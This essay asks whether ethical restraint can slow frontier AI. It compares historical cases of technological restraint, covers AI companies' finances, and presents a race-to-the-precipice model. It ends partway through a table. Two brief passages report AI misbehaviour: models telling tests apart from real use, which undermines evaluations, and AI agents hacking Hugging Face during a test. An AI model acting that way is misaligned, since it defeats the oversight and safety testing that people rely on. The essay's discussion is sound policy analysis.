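# Could Ethical Restraint Slow AI Development, and What Would Controllable Progress Require?

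## What would it mean to slow AI development deliberately?

Slowing AI development deliberately means choosing to improve the most capable AI systems more slowly than money, chips and talent would allow. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and some AI developers have proposed ways to do this, often using the same words ("pause", "slowdown", "moratorium") for plans that have little in common. Understanding how the plans differ requires some background on what these systems are and why they keep improving.

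"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the few developers who build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. "General-purpose" means that a single system can write software, answer medical questions and summarise a contract, where older programs each did one job. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a system learns by processing an enormous number of examples through a network of simple connected units. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections. Nobody writes down the rules that the network ends up following, which is a large part of why its builders struggle to explain it.

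### What moves the frontier

Progress has come mainly from compute (the processing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems), better algorithms, and data. By the end of 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year and training datasets about 2.5-fold. Algorithms were improving by roughly a factor of three a year, though the plausible range was two to six. At a factor of three, a developer can match last year's performance with a third of the compute.

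These inputs partly substitute for one another. If governments froze the size of training runs for two years and did nothing else, and efficiency tripled each year, the same chips could then do the work of nine times as many. For this reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, restricts some AI research as well as large collections of chips.

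The inputs also include people, who choose the experiments, write the code and decide which results to believe. AI systems now do a growing part of this work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's newly merged code in May 2026. If AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same, the process is called recursive self-improvement. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, retells that history and treats the explosion as a speculative idea that companies have an interest in promoting.

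Some of the disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) explains that companies use the term for anything from AI giving some help with the next model to AI working with full autonomy. AI has been giving that kind of help for years, but Anthropic said it had not reached the stricter version, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without people.

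The stages in between can still change the pace a great deal, but the parts of a job that stay slow cap the speed of the whole, a limit engineers call Amdahl's law. If machines did 80% of the research instantly and people did the other 20% at their old speed, research would go five times as fast. An explosion in Good's sense would require that 20% to shrink too.

### Five things people call a slowdown

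In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy argued for permanent technology bans under the name "relinquishment", as Matthijs Maas recounts in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay on the history of technological restraint. Hardly anyone asks for such a ban on all of AI. Most proposals foresee an end to the restrictions, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), because a broad ban would lose the benefits along with the risks. A ban on building stronger systems also does nothing about existing ones. Under the training limits that *The Closing Window* (2026) considers, people could keep running today's models.

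A pause is a temporary halt to the training or development of more capable systems. Safety research can continue during a pause, and so can much ordinary AI work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), for example, would allow narrow systems for biology and medicine even under a long moratorium. But chip factories also keep running, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines how this affects a pause between rival states. If a country's stock of chips doubles while everyone keeps to the agreement, a secret training run that would have taken a year at the start might take six months at the end. The capability gap between the rivals has not changed, but each has less time to notice the other cheating.

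Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which frontier capabilities improve, without halting development. The nonprofit AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists ways to do this, including reserving most of a company's compute for customers and safety research, and requiring a waiting period before developers may use a new model for AI research. Axios' *First look* reports that the same group wants the approach to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Pacing would only delay superintelligence, so it doesn't address the objection that superintelligence should never exist.

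Limits on certain uses constrain what people do with a system, not how capable it becomes. A government might forbid AI control of nuclear weapons, or require data centre operators to monitor for work on biological weapons. The model would still have the ability to do these things, and its successor would probably be better at them. Such limits are weakest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot recall them and users can remove the safeguards. A rule against using AI for AI research, however, would also directly limit how fast the most advanced systems improve.

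The remaining approach is to speed up safety work relative to capabilities, which philosophers and policy researchers call differential technological development. It need not slow AI development at all. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a "safety floor" that moves compute from serving customers to safety research and leaves capability research unchanged. More powerful systems then arrive on the same date, and the hope is that people are better prepared for them.

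A regulator would probably struggle to enforce such a rule, because most research advances both safety and capabilities. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful. The AI Futures Project suggests addressing this by requiring companies to publish whatever they do with their safety compute. A company that used this compute to advance capabilities would then bear the full cost but share the gains with its competitors. However, if the rule requires too much openness, companies may keep their best models and methods out of experiments they have to publish.

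### Restraint, caution and obedience

Law or self-interest could bring about any of these. Ethical restraint is narrower. It means choosing, without being compelled, to hold back from something profitable or useful because it may harm others. A company that delays a product because it fears lawsuits or because a statute requires the delay is not showing ethical restraint in this sense. A rough test is whether the company would still hold back if the lawsuits and the statute went away.

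Developers can deliberately slow a technology at any scale, from one person to a whole profession. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos in 1944, once it was clear that Germany was not building a bomb. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition software in 2020, citing mass surveillance and racial profiling, though the product had earned the company little. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their whole profession to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments until someone had assessed the hazards, and their colleagues complied.

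Maas's essay in Verfassungsblog gives examples of restraint by states. The United States held back from nuclear-powered cruise missiles and other exotic ways of delivering nuclear weapons because of concern over the risks and its treaty commitments. A group of states gave up Vietnam-era weather-control programmes by treaty. Treaties blur the line between restraint and obedience a little, because a state that freely signs one is exercising restraint, and once it has signed, it is also obeying the law.

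Maas finds that states often dropped a technology because it looked unworkable or too expensive, or because officials were fighting one another. Moral concern seems to have been the main reason in only a few cases. So a technology that nobody built is weak evidence of ethical restraint until we know why it wasn't built.

Restraint can also be conditional. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. That would still mean giving up income for the sake of others, so it counts as ethical restraint in the sense above. But the company would keep its position relative to rivals, and the offer commits it to very little until someone can verify whether those rivals have slowed down.

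### Comprehensible and controllable

Slowing AI development is only useful if people can use the extra time, and most advocates of slowing down want AI to become better understood and easier to control. An AI system is comprehensible if people can measure, predict and explain what it can do, and controllable if they can limit, correct or stop it.

Developers only partly understand current AI systems. They can predict average performance fairly well, because each tenfold increase in training compute has tended to bring a similar improvement across a millionfold range of model sizes. Particular abilities are harder to predict. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers, where models improved abruptly once people prompted them to work step by step. Measuring how models behave is also difficult, because they increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes test results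 a weaker guide to behavior in use. Developers are least able to explain why models behave as they do, because researchers still understand little of what happens inside them.

Understanding a system and being able to control it are separate properties. A system that nobody understands may still have a working off-switch, and researchers who thoroughly understood an open-weight model would still have no way to withdraw the copies. Bengio and colleagues describe a complete loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They judged that systems up to the end of 2025 lacked the capabilities for that. In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during a test run by OpenAI. The incident falls well short of the definition, but it does show agents causing harm beyond the test itself.

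Understanding and control apply to the growth of AI capabilities as well as to individual systems. People might understand and control every model now in use without knowing how fast the next ones will improve or being able to change that pace.

### From the pause letter to the superintelligence statement

The first slowdown proposal to reach a wide public was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors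 would oversee. The letter said explicitly that AI development in general could continue. It appealed first to ethical restraint, but asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly.

*Why They're Worried* (2023), an interview study, found that the signatories disagreed about the letter itself, about whether present harms or human extinction deserved more attention, and about remedies. But they shared a wish for their field to slow down and consider the context of its work.

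Silicon Valley did not heed the call for a pause, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have been premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The point about learning is fair, but the absence of harm is weaker evidence against a pause, since a precaution against an unlikely disaster usually looks unnecessary afterwards. The paper's own model can also support a pause. People learn about a technology by waiting as well as by developing it, and where development is irreversible, holding back today keeps open the choice of stopping later.

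On 22 October 2025 the same institute published a much shorter demand, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The SpaceDaily report *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 initial signatories, and the total later passed 134,000. Signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon from the American right and Susan Rice from the Obama administration. In a poll the institute released at the same time, 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe and controllable. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from a campaigning organisation.

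Newspapers called this a ban, though the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). It is perhaps best described as a pause on one class of system that ends when certain conditions are met, rather than on a date as in the 2023 letter. The text doesn't specify who would judge whether the conditions are met, so the prohibition could last a few years or forever. The 2023 letter's GPT-4 line also let developers tell roughly which training runs it covered. The prohibition has no equivalent, and nobody can say in advance which run will produce superintelligence.

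No general prohibition followed. A coalition including trade unions and religious groups repeated the demand in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) that March, and by the summer employees and heads of the leading developers were also asking for ways to control the pace of frontier AI development. At the United Nations in September, 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. In *Statement*, the institute's president, Aguirre (2026), responded that week by demanding licensing, liability and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, singling out recursive self-improvement.

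## Has moral concern ever slowed a powerful technology?

Moral concern has slowed powerful technologies several times, but seldom for long when someone stood to gain a lot by going ahead. Five cases help explain when it works: gene splicing in the 1970s, secrecy about nuclear fission around 1940, the ban on biological weapons, the editing of human embryos, and the current effort to stop anyone from creating mirror-image bacteria.

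### Scientists restraining themselves

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, joins pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. By July 1974, when the method had become easy enough for many laboratories to use, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the method and had the most to gain from using it.

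No law backed the request for a moratorium, and no violation came to light. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the moratorium with precautions matched to each experiment's risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few would stay off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned this into rules in June 1976. The rules bound only researchers it funded, though companies generally followed them too. The agency began relaxing them in 1979 because the feared harms had not appeared.

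The full moratorium lasted about seven months, and some work waited a year or two longer. The pause may have set back some research, but it did not stop the field from developing. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and by 1978 its scientists had made human insulin in bacteria.

German chemists split the uranium atom at the end of 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that a bomb might be possible if each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms. In 1939 he asked colleagues in America, Britain and France to keep their measurements from Germany by not publishing them. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused, and that spring his group published evidence that each split released several neutrons. The agreement collapsed within weeks. Before the end of April, scientists in Germany had written to their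 government about nuclear explosives.

A second attempt to withhold fission research, in 1940, went better. American journals sent fission papers to a committee, and authors agreed to delay publication. The journals recorded who had found what first, so nobody lost credit by staying silent. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, suggests a similar arrangement for AI research. The results that Fermi and Szilard held back included a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, using impure graphite, concluded that graphite would not work and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them.

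Withholding papers also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had disappeared and warned Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. By then government secrecy had replaced the physicists' voluntary restraint. The physicists had also been concerned about who would get the bomb first, and Szilard himself had urged the United States to start work on one. Their restraint may have slowed Germany, but it did not slow the technology as a whole.

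### A treaty and a secret programme

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, and more than 180 states have joined. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had helped draft it, expanded its programme after signing. That programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

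In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious, but learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the treaty, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

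The Soviet programme is the best example in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical. But conscience was only part of the reason for American restraint. Nixon's advisers doubted that biological weapons were much use on a battlefield, and they didn't want poorer states to acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States also had thousands of nuclear warheads, so it could give up anthrax without feeling much weaker.

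### Edited children

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo in a way that later generations inherit. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made this practical in the 2010s. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to go ahead before researchers had settled the safety questions and society had reached broad agreement. In 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited to resist HIV, and a third child was born later. Several foreign scientists had known something of the plan beforehand but did not stop it.

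A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made it a specific crime to implant edited embryos. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the country's drug regulator from considering trials that would do this. By 2020 about 75 countries prohibited it and no country expressly allowed it. Scientists also renewed their own request in 2019, when a group that included Paul Berg called for a global moratorium.

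Grace finds this case striking because countries have held back without negotiating a treaty, even though genetic enhancement might make them more competitive. That restraint may soon face more pressure. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study embryo editing. Three gene-therapy organisations asked for a ten-year moratorium that year.

### Mirror bacteria

The molecules of life have a "handedness". WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that natural proteins use almost only left-handed amino acids, while natural sugars are right-handed. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would have the opposite handedness. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria might not recognise it, and most antibiotics would probably not work on it. In the worst case, it could infect people, animals and plants with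 little to stop it.

Nobody has made a mirror cell, but Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports that the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million in 2019 to a team that hoped to build them, and that Chinese and European funders supported related work. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published a warning in *Science*, asking that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that the dangers were not extraordinary. Some of these scientists had worked toward creating mirror cells themselves. One of them, the biologist Kate Adamala, now fears irreversible ecological damage, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

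Scientists have so far heeded the call not to create mirror life. In a statement published by Think Global Health, a team said it knew of no scientist still working towards it, and BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) found no known project that July. This restraint depends mostly on scientists' opinion of one another and funders' refusal to pay for the work. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, but Ireland reported in February that no major scientific body had imposed one. The *Statement on research with potential misuse risk* from UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, lists mirror organisms among examples of risky research but does not ban them.

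The United States Government (2026) went further in July, barring federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms as part of a policy on dangerous biology. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November. An institution that fails to report forbidden work can lose its funding and may be ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy does not forbid purely computational design, and stopping privately funded work would require new legislation, according to the policy. This gap predates the policy, and Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the country has no general biosafety law with enforceable penalties. The policy also covers far more than mirror life, and Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) quotes specialists who fear that its wider restrictions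 will weaken preparation for outbreaks.

Scientists still disagree about where to draw the line. Experts at a British roundtable, in notes published by the Government Office for Science, wanted a clear distinction between mirror molecules, which may make good medicines, and anything that can replicate itself. The hard case is a mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machine cells use to assemble proteins. It could make useful molecules outside any cell, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror bacterium. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote a later warning, told BBC Science Focus that a line just short of disaster is too risky, because crossing it even slightly leaves the world exposed.

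There is also some doubt about the danger. The biochemist David Perrin points out that short mirror peptides have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness. Researchers can test both points without building a mirror cell, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for such experiments.

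All this restraint has come early. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that the technology is 10 to 30 years away. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* repeats a less reassuring remark by the geneticist George Church: "somebody who is sufficiently mischievous could start with what we've already published". Still, so far nobody has had to give up a product that they could sell next year.

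### The conditions compared

The table sets the five cases beside frontier AI. The entries are rough judgements, and several changed over time.

| Case | Gain forgone | Capable actors | Visibility of violations | Clarity of the line | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Months of research; no industry yet | Laboratories in several countries, increasing fast | Low until publication | High: named types of experiment | Weakened bacteria and secure laboratories |
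| Fission secrecy, 1939–42 | Scientific credit | A handful of physics groups | High: a violation was a published paper | High | Delayed publication with credit preserved, from 1940 |
| Biological weapons, since 1972 | Modest for nuclear powers, larger for others | Many states | Low | Low: often depends on purpose | Nuclear and conventional weapons |
| Heritable genome editing | Small so far | Many clinics and laboratories | Low until someone announces a birth | High: no pregnancy from an edited embryo | Embryo screening, for most couples |
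| Mirror bacteria | Very small | None yet | Low | High for the organism, disputed for its parts | Chemical synthesis of mirror molecules |
| Frontier AI | Very large, and companies already collect part of it | A few developers, with others following | High for large data centres, low for research | Low | Existing models and narrow systems, in part |

Restraint held best where the gain was small, the limit was clear and people had another way to get most of what they wanted. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage that the bacteria seem to lack. WHO adds that chemists can probably make enough mirror molecules for medicine without using living mirror bacteria to produce them.

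The visibility of violations mattered less in these cases than one might expect. Violations were hard to see in four of the five, and restraint still held reasonably well in three of those. The 1939 fission agreement had a clear line and visible violations, but it failed because one group refused to join and the others then had no reason to keep quiet. Five cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since people remember these five because they were dramatic.

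### Is restraint more common than it looks?

Grace disputes the assumption that people will inevitably build any profitable technology. Her essay lists valuable technologies that concern about safety or ethics seems to have slowed drastically, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and much medical research. For example, American regulators forbade human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

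Grace also thinks that economic forces are weaker than people suppose, even when nobody objects to a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year at the time. Coordination also doesn't require a treaty. People may hold back because each sees the danger, or because their peers would shun them.

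Grace uses a simple game to answer the objection that AI is an arms race. Two players each choose whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. Under these rules, each does better by building, whatever the other does. Now suppose that any building brings a 50% chance of a disaster in which both players lose ten units. A player who builds alone can then expect to lose one unit, so it is better to hold back if the other does. If the other builds, a player can expect to lose ten units by holding back and six by building. Each player should therefore do whatever the other does, and mutual restraint is stable once both expect it.

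This depends heavily on the numbers. With these payoffs, building is always the better choice until the chance of disaster reaches 45%, far above the 5–10% chance of extinction that Grace cites as the median AI researcher's estimate. But Grace made the payoffs up, and human extinction is surely more than ten times as bad as the cost of building. If disaster meant a loss of 100 units and the prize stayed at ten, mutual restraint would become stable at a risk of about 8%. The model can't show which payoffs are realistic, but it does show that "the other side will build it anyway" is a reason to race only under certain assumptions.

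In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Matthijs Maas counted about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned, and said many needed much more analysis. In an essay in Verfassungsblog, he argues that we underestimate restraint because history books barely mention weapons that were never built. Hindsight adds to the problem, because people assume that a project a state dropped could never have worked. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, for instance, ended without a bomb.

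The point about memory is a good one, but searching for cases of restraint also introduces bias. Maas lists the early electric car, which declined partly because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine. But petrol cars could also travel much further.

### Moral concern apart from cost, law and demand

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter definition, counting only cases in which somebody could expect substantial value from a technology and gave it up over harms that would not directly affect them. Most of the bioweapons case fails that standard, at least for the United States, because the military value was doubtful. Restraint on genome editing partly reflects weak demand, since most couples at risk of passing on a disease can screen their embryos instead. Forgoing mirror bacteria also means giving up little of value.

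Gene splicing is the clearest of the five cases. The experiments were cheap, legal and ready to run, and scientists badly wanted to run them. Without the worry about harm, they would almost certainly have gone ahead in 1974. Their motives were mixed, because they would have been the first people exposed to any dangerous bacteria, and many hoped that regulating themselves would keep politicians from intervening. Moral concern without legal force therefore delayed the work by several months, in a small profession whose members knew and depended on one another.

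AI Impacts looked for larger examples and studied three. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. It estimates that not deliberately infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines lost value in the same range, as well as 100,000 to a million lives. For nuclear power in countries that resisted it, the estimate is $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

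The totals are enormous, but it isn't clear that anyone in particular turned the money down. An earlier vaccine would have saved many lives without necessarily earning Pfizer much more. AI Impacts calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

In two of the three cases, moral concern also worked through institutions with the power to refuse or restrict. Ethics boards stopped the vaccine trials, and safety regulators raised the cost of American nuclear plants about tenfold by AI Impacts' estimate. Such bodies take the blame when something they approved goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well, so they lean towards refusal. This makes them effective at slowing technologies, sometimes including ones that would have saved lives. It is a little artificial to ask whether ethics or law was responsible, because public outrage over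 abusive medical experiments helped create the ethics boards, which went on restraining researchers long after the outrage had faded.

Geoengineering comes closer to restraint by opinion alone. Climate scientists treated research on it as taboo for decades, until the editor of a major climate journal broke with this norm in 2006. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. A small community's norm can hold back something valuable, but a few respected people can end it.

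### Is AI too different?

The usual objection to these precedents is that the profits were smaller, the technologies moved more slowly and cheating was easier to detect. The claim about cheating is the weakest of the three. A biological weapons plant can pass for a vaccine factory, and He Jiankui needed only a small team and a few willing couples. Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which is harder to hide. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine, and research on better algorithms needs no conspicuous building. Outsiders would therefore need ways to check what the chips are being used for, but they would start with more to look at than bioweapons inspectors would have had, if any had been sent.

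The objection about speed is half right, because gene splicing and fission also moved quickly. Scientists asked for the 1974 moratorium less than two years after they first spliced DNA, and the first atomic bomb exploded less than seven years after the discovery of fission. But these fast technologies left only months for restraint, or only one side held back, while mirror biologists have a decade or more to debate work on mirror ribosomes. AI policymakers have to work on a timetable closer to that of gene splicing and fission.

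Only a few developers currently build the most capable AI systems, fewer than the number of laboratories that could splice genes in 1974, which makes restraint easier to coordinate. This advantage shrinks as better algorithms let more developers build capable systems.

A clear line is harder to draw for AI than for embryo editing. A court can apply the rule "Do not start a pregnancy with an edited embryo," but AI abilities grow by degrees, and the same model may help both a chemist and a poisoner. The Asilomar scientists could at least name the experiments they feared. AI developers could draw lines around particular activities, such as using AI to automate AI research, but they would face the mirror-ribosome argument over every useful step toward those activities.

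Narrow medical systems and today's models are only partial substitutes, because neither would satisfy a company or army that wants the most capable system in order to stay ahead of a rival.

Some differences between AI and earlier technologies raise the stakes without making restraint easier. AI Impacts notes that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so rules that most people follow remove most of the risk. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, a record as good as nuclear power's would not be enough. One scientist broke the norm on embryo editing, and three children bear the consequences. The treaty on biological weapons survived two decades of Soviet cheating partly because the Soviet Union never used the weapons it made in a major war.

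The objection is strongest on profit, because AI companies can collect much of the value themselves, and do so before the dangerous stage arrives. The total value at stake is not quite the right measure, since geoengineering may also be worth trillions. Maas observes that states and firms found it easier to give up technologies with a long, uncertain path and nothing profitable to sell along the way. AI developers sell each model while they build the next. In 2023, AI Impacts cited Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI as evidence that investors expected to capture the gains. The scientists who stopped splicing genes in 1974 had careers to protect, but they had no shareholders to answer to and no customers to lose to competitors.

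## Why is it hard for one AI company to slow down alone?

AI companies stand to lose far more by holding back than the gene-splicing scientists did. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). Its initial public offering in November valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). OpenAI took in less, but its third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

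### The bills

Much of this money goes on compute, which companies order long before they use it. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for compute, according to its prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). That is about eight times its revenue for those nine months. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic slowed down, it would probably still owe most of this.

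The companies that own the data centres have also spent heavily. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect combined capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the past year. It also reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, lost almost 13% of its market value in a day when its results disappointed investors, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled.

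Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand still exceeded supply, so companies that slowed down could keep these data centres busy for some time by selling the models they already have. But a company that slows down alone risks losing customers to a competitor with a better model.

### What a few months' lead is worth

OpenAI's autumn gives a rough idea of how much revenue a company might lose by slowing down alone. Its newest model, GPT-6.2, had a disappointing debut, and insiders largely blame this for two months without sales growth, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. At the end of November, the company was earning about $50 billion a year, which was about $12 billion, or nearly 20%, below its target. The model can't account for all of the shortfall, since OpenAI had also cut its prices and the target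 may have been too ambitious. But a company that slowed down alone could fall further short because, unlike OpenAI, it might have no new model to sell.

Companies also lose their leads quickly. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in the second quarter, and OpenAI grew by nearly half in the third, then stalled. In *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Axios wrote in June that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting" and that the market was unlikely to be winner-take-all. If so, a company that fell a few months behind would lose a lot of money but could recover.

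Investors may not wait for a company to recover from a slowdown. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put off the company's share offering, saying that it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. By December OpenAI was preparing to list in 2027, and its president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo to make "time-discounted revenue" their main goal. This measure values a dollar earned soon more than a dollar earned later, so a delay counts as a loss even if the sale eventually happens. In the memo, described in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026), Brockman also told staff to plan six months ahead instead of two years. He allowed some long-term bets, such as drug development, but a proposal to hold back a finished model would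 do badly on time-discounted revenue.

Anthropic has more freedom. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its seven founders hold most of the power through a special class of shares, and that its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in hand before the share offering. Anthropic could therefore afford a slower year if its founders wanted one.

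Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access) but wants the rest of pacing to apply to the whole industry. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop" of recursive self-improvement. If that is right, the quick changes of lead in 2026 are a poor guide to the future, because a company a few months ahead could use its better models to extend its lead, and its rivals might never catch up.

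### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how such a race affects safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

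A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model is then solved for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team then gains *e* by having built it. But the team also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

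*s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

The safety level *s* falls when there are more teams or more enmity between them. It rises with *μ*, because skill then has more effect on who wins the race and cutting corners has less.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve two cases in which teams know more. In the first, each team knows only its own capability, and in the second, it also knows the others'. The table gives the chance of disaster calculated from their formulas when *μ* = 2.

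| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
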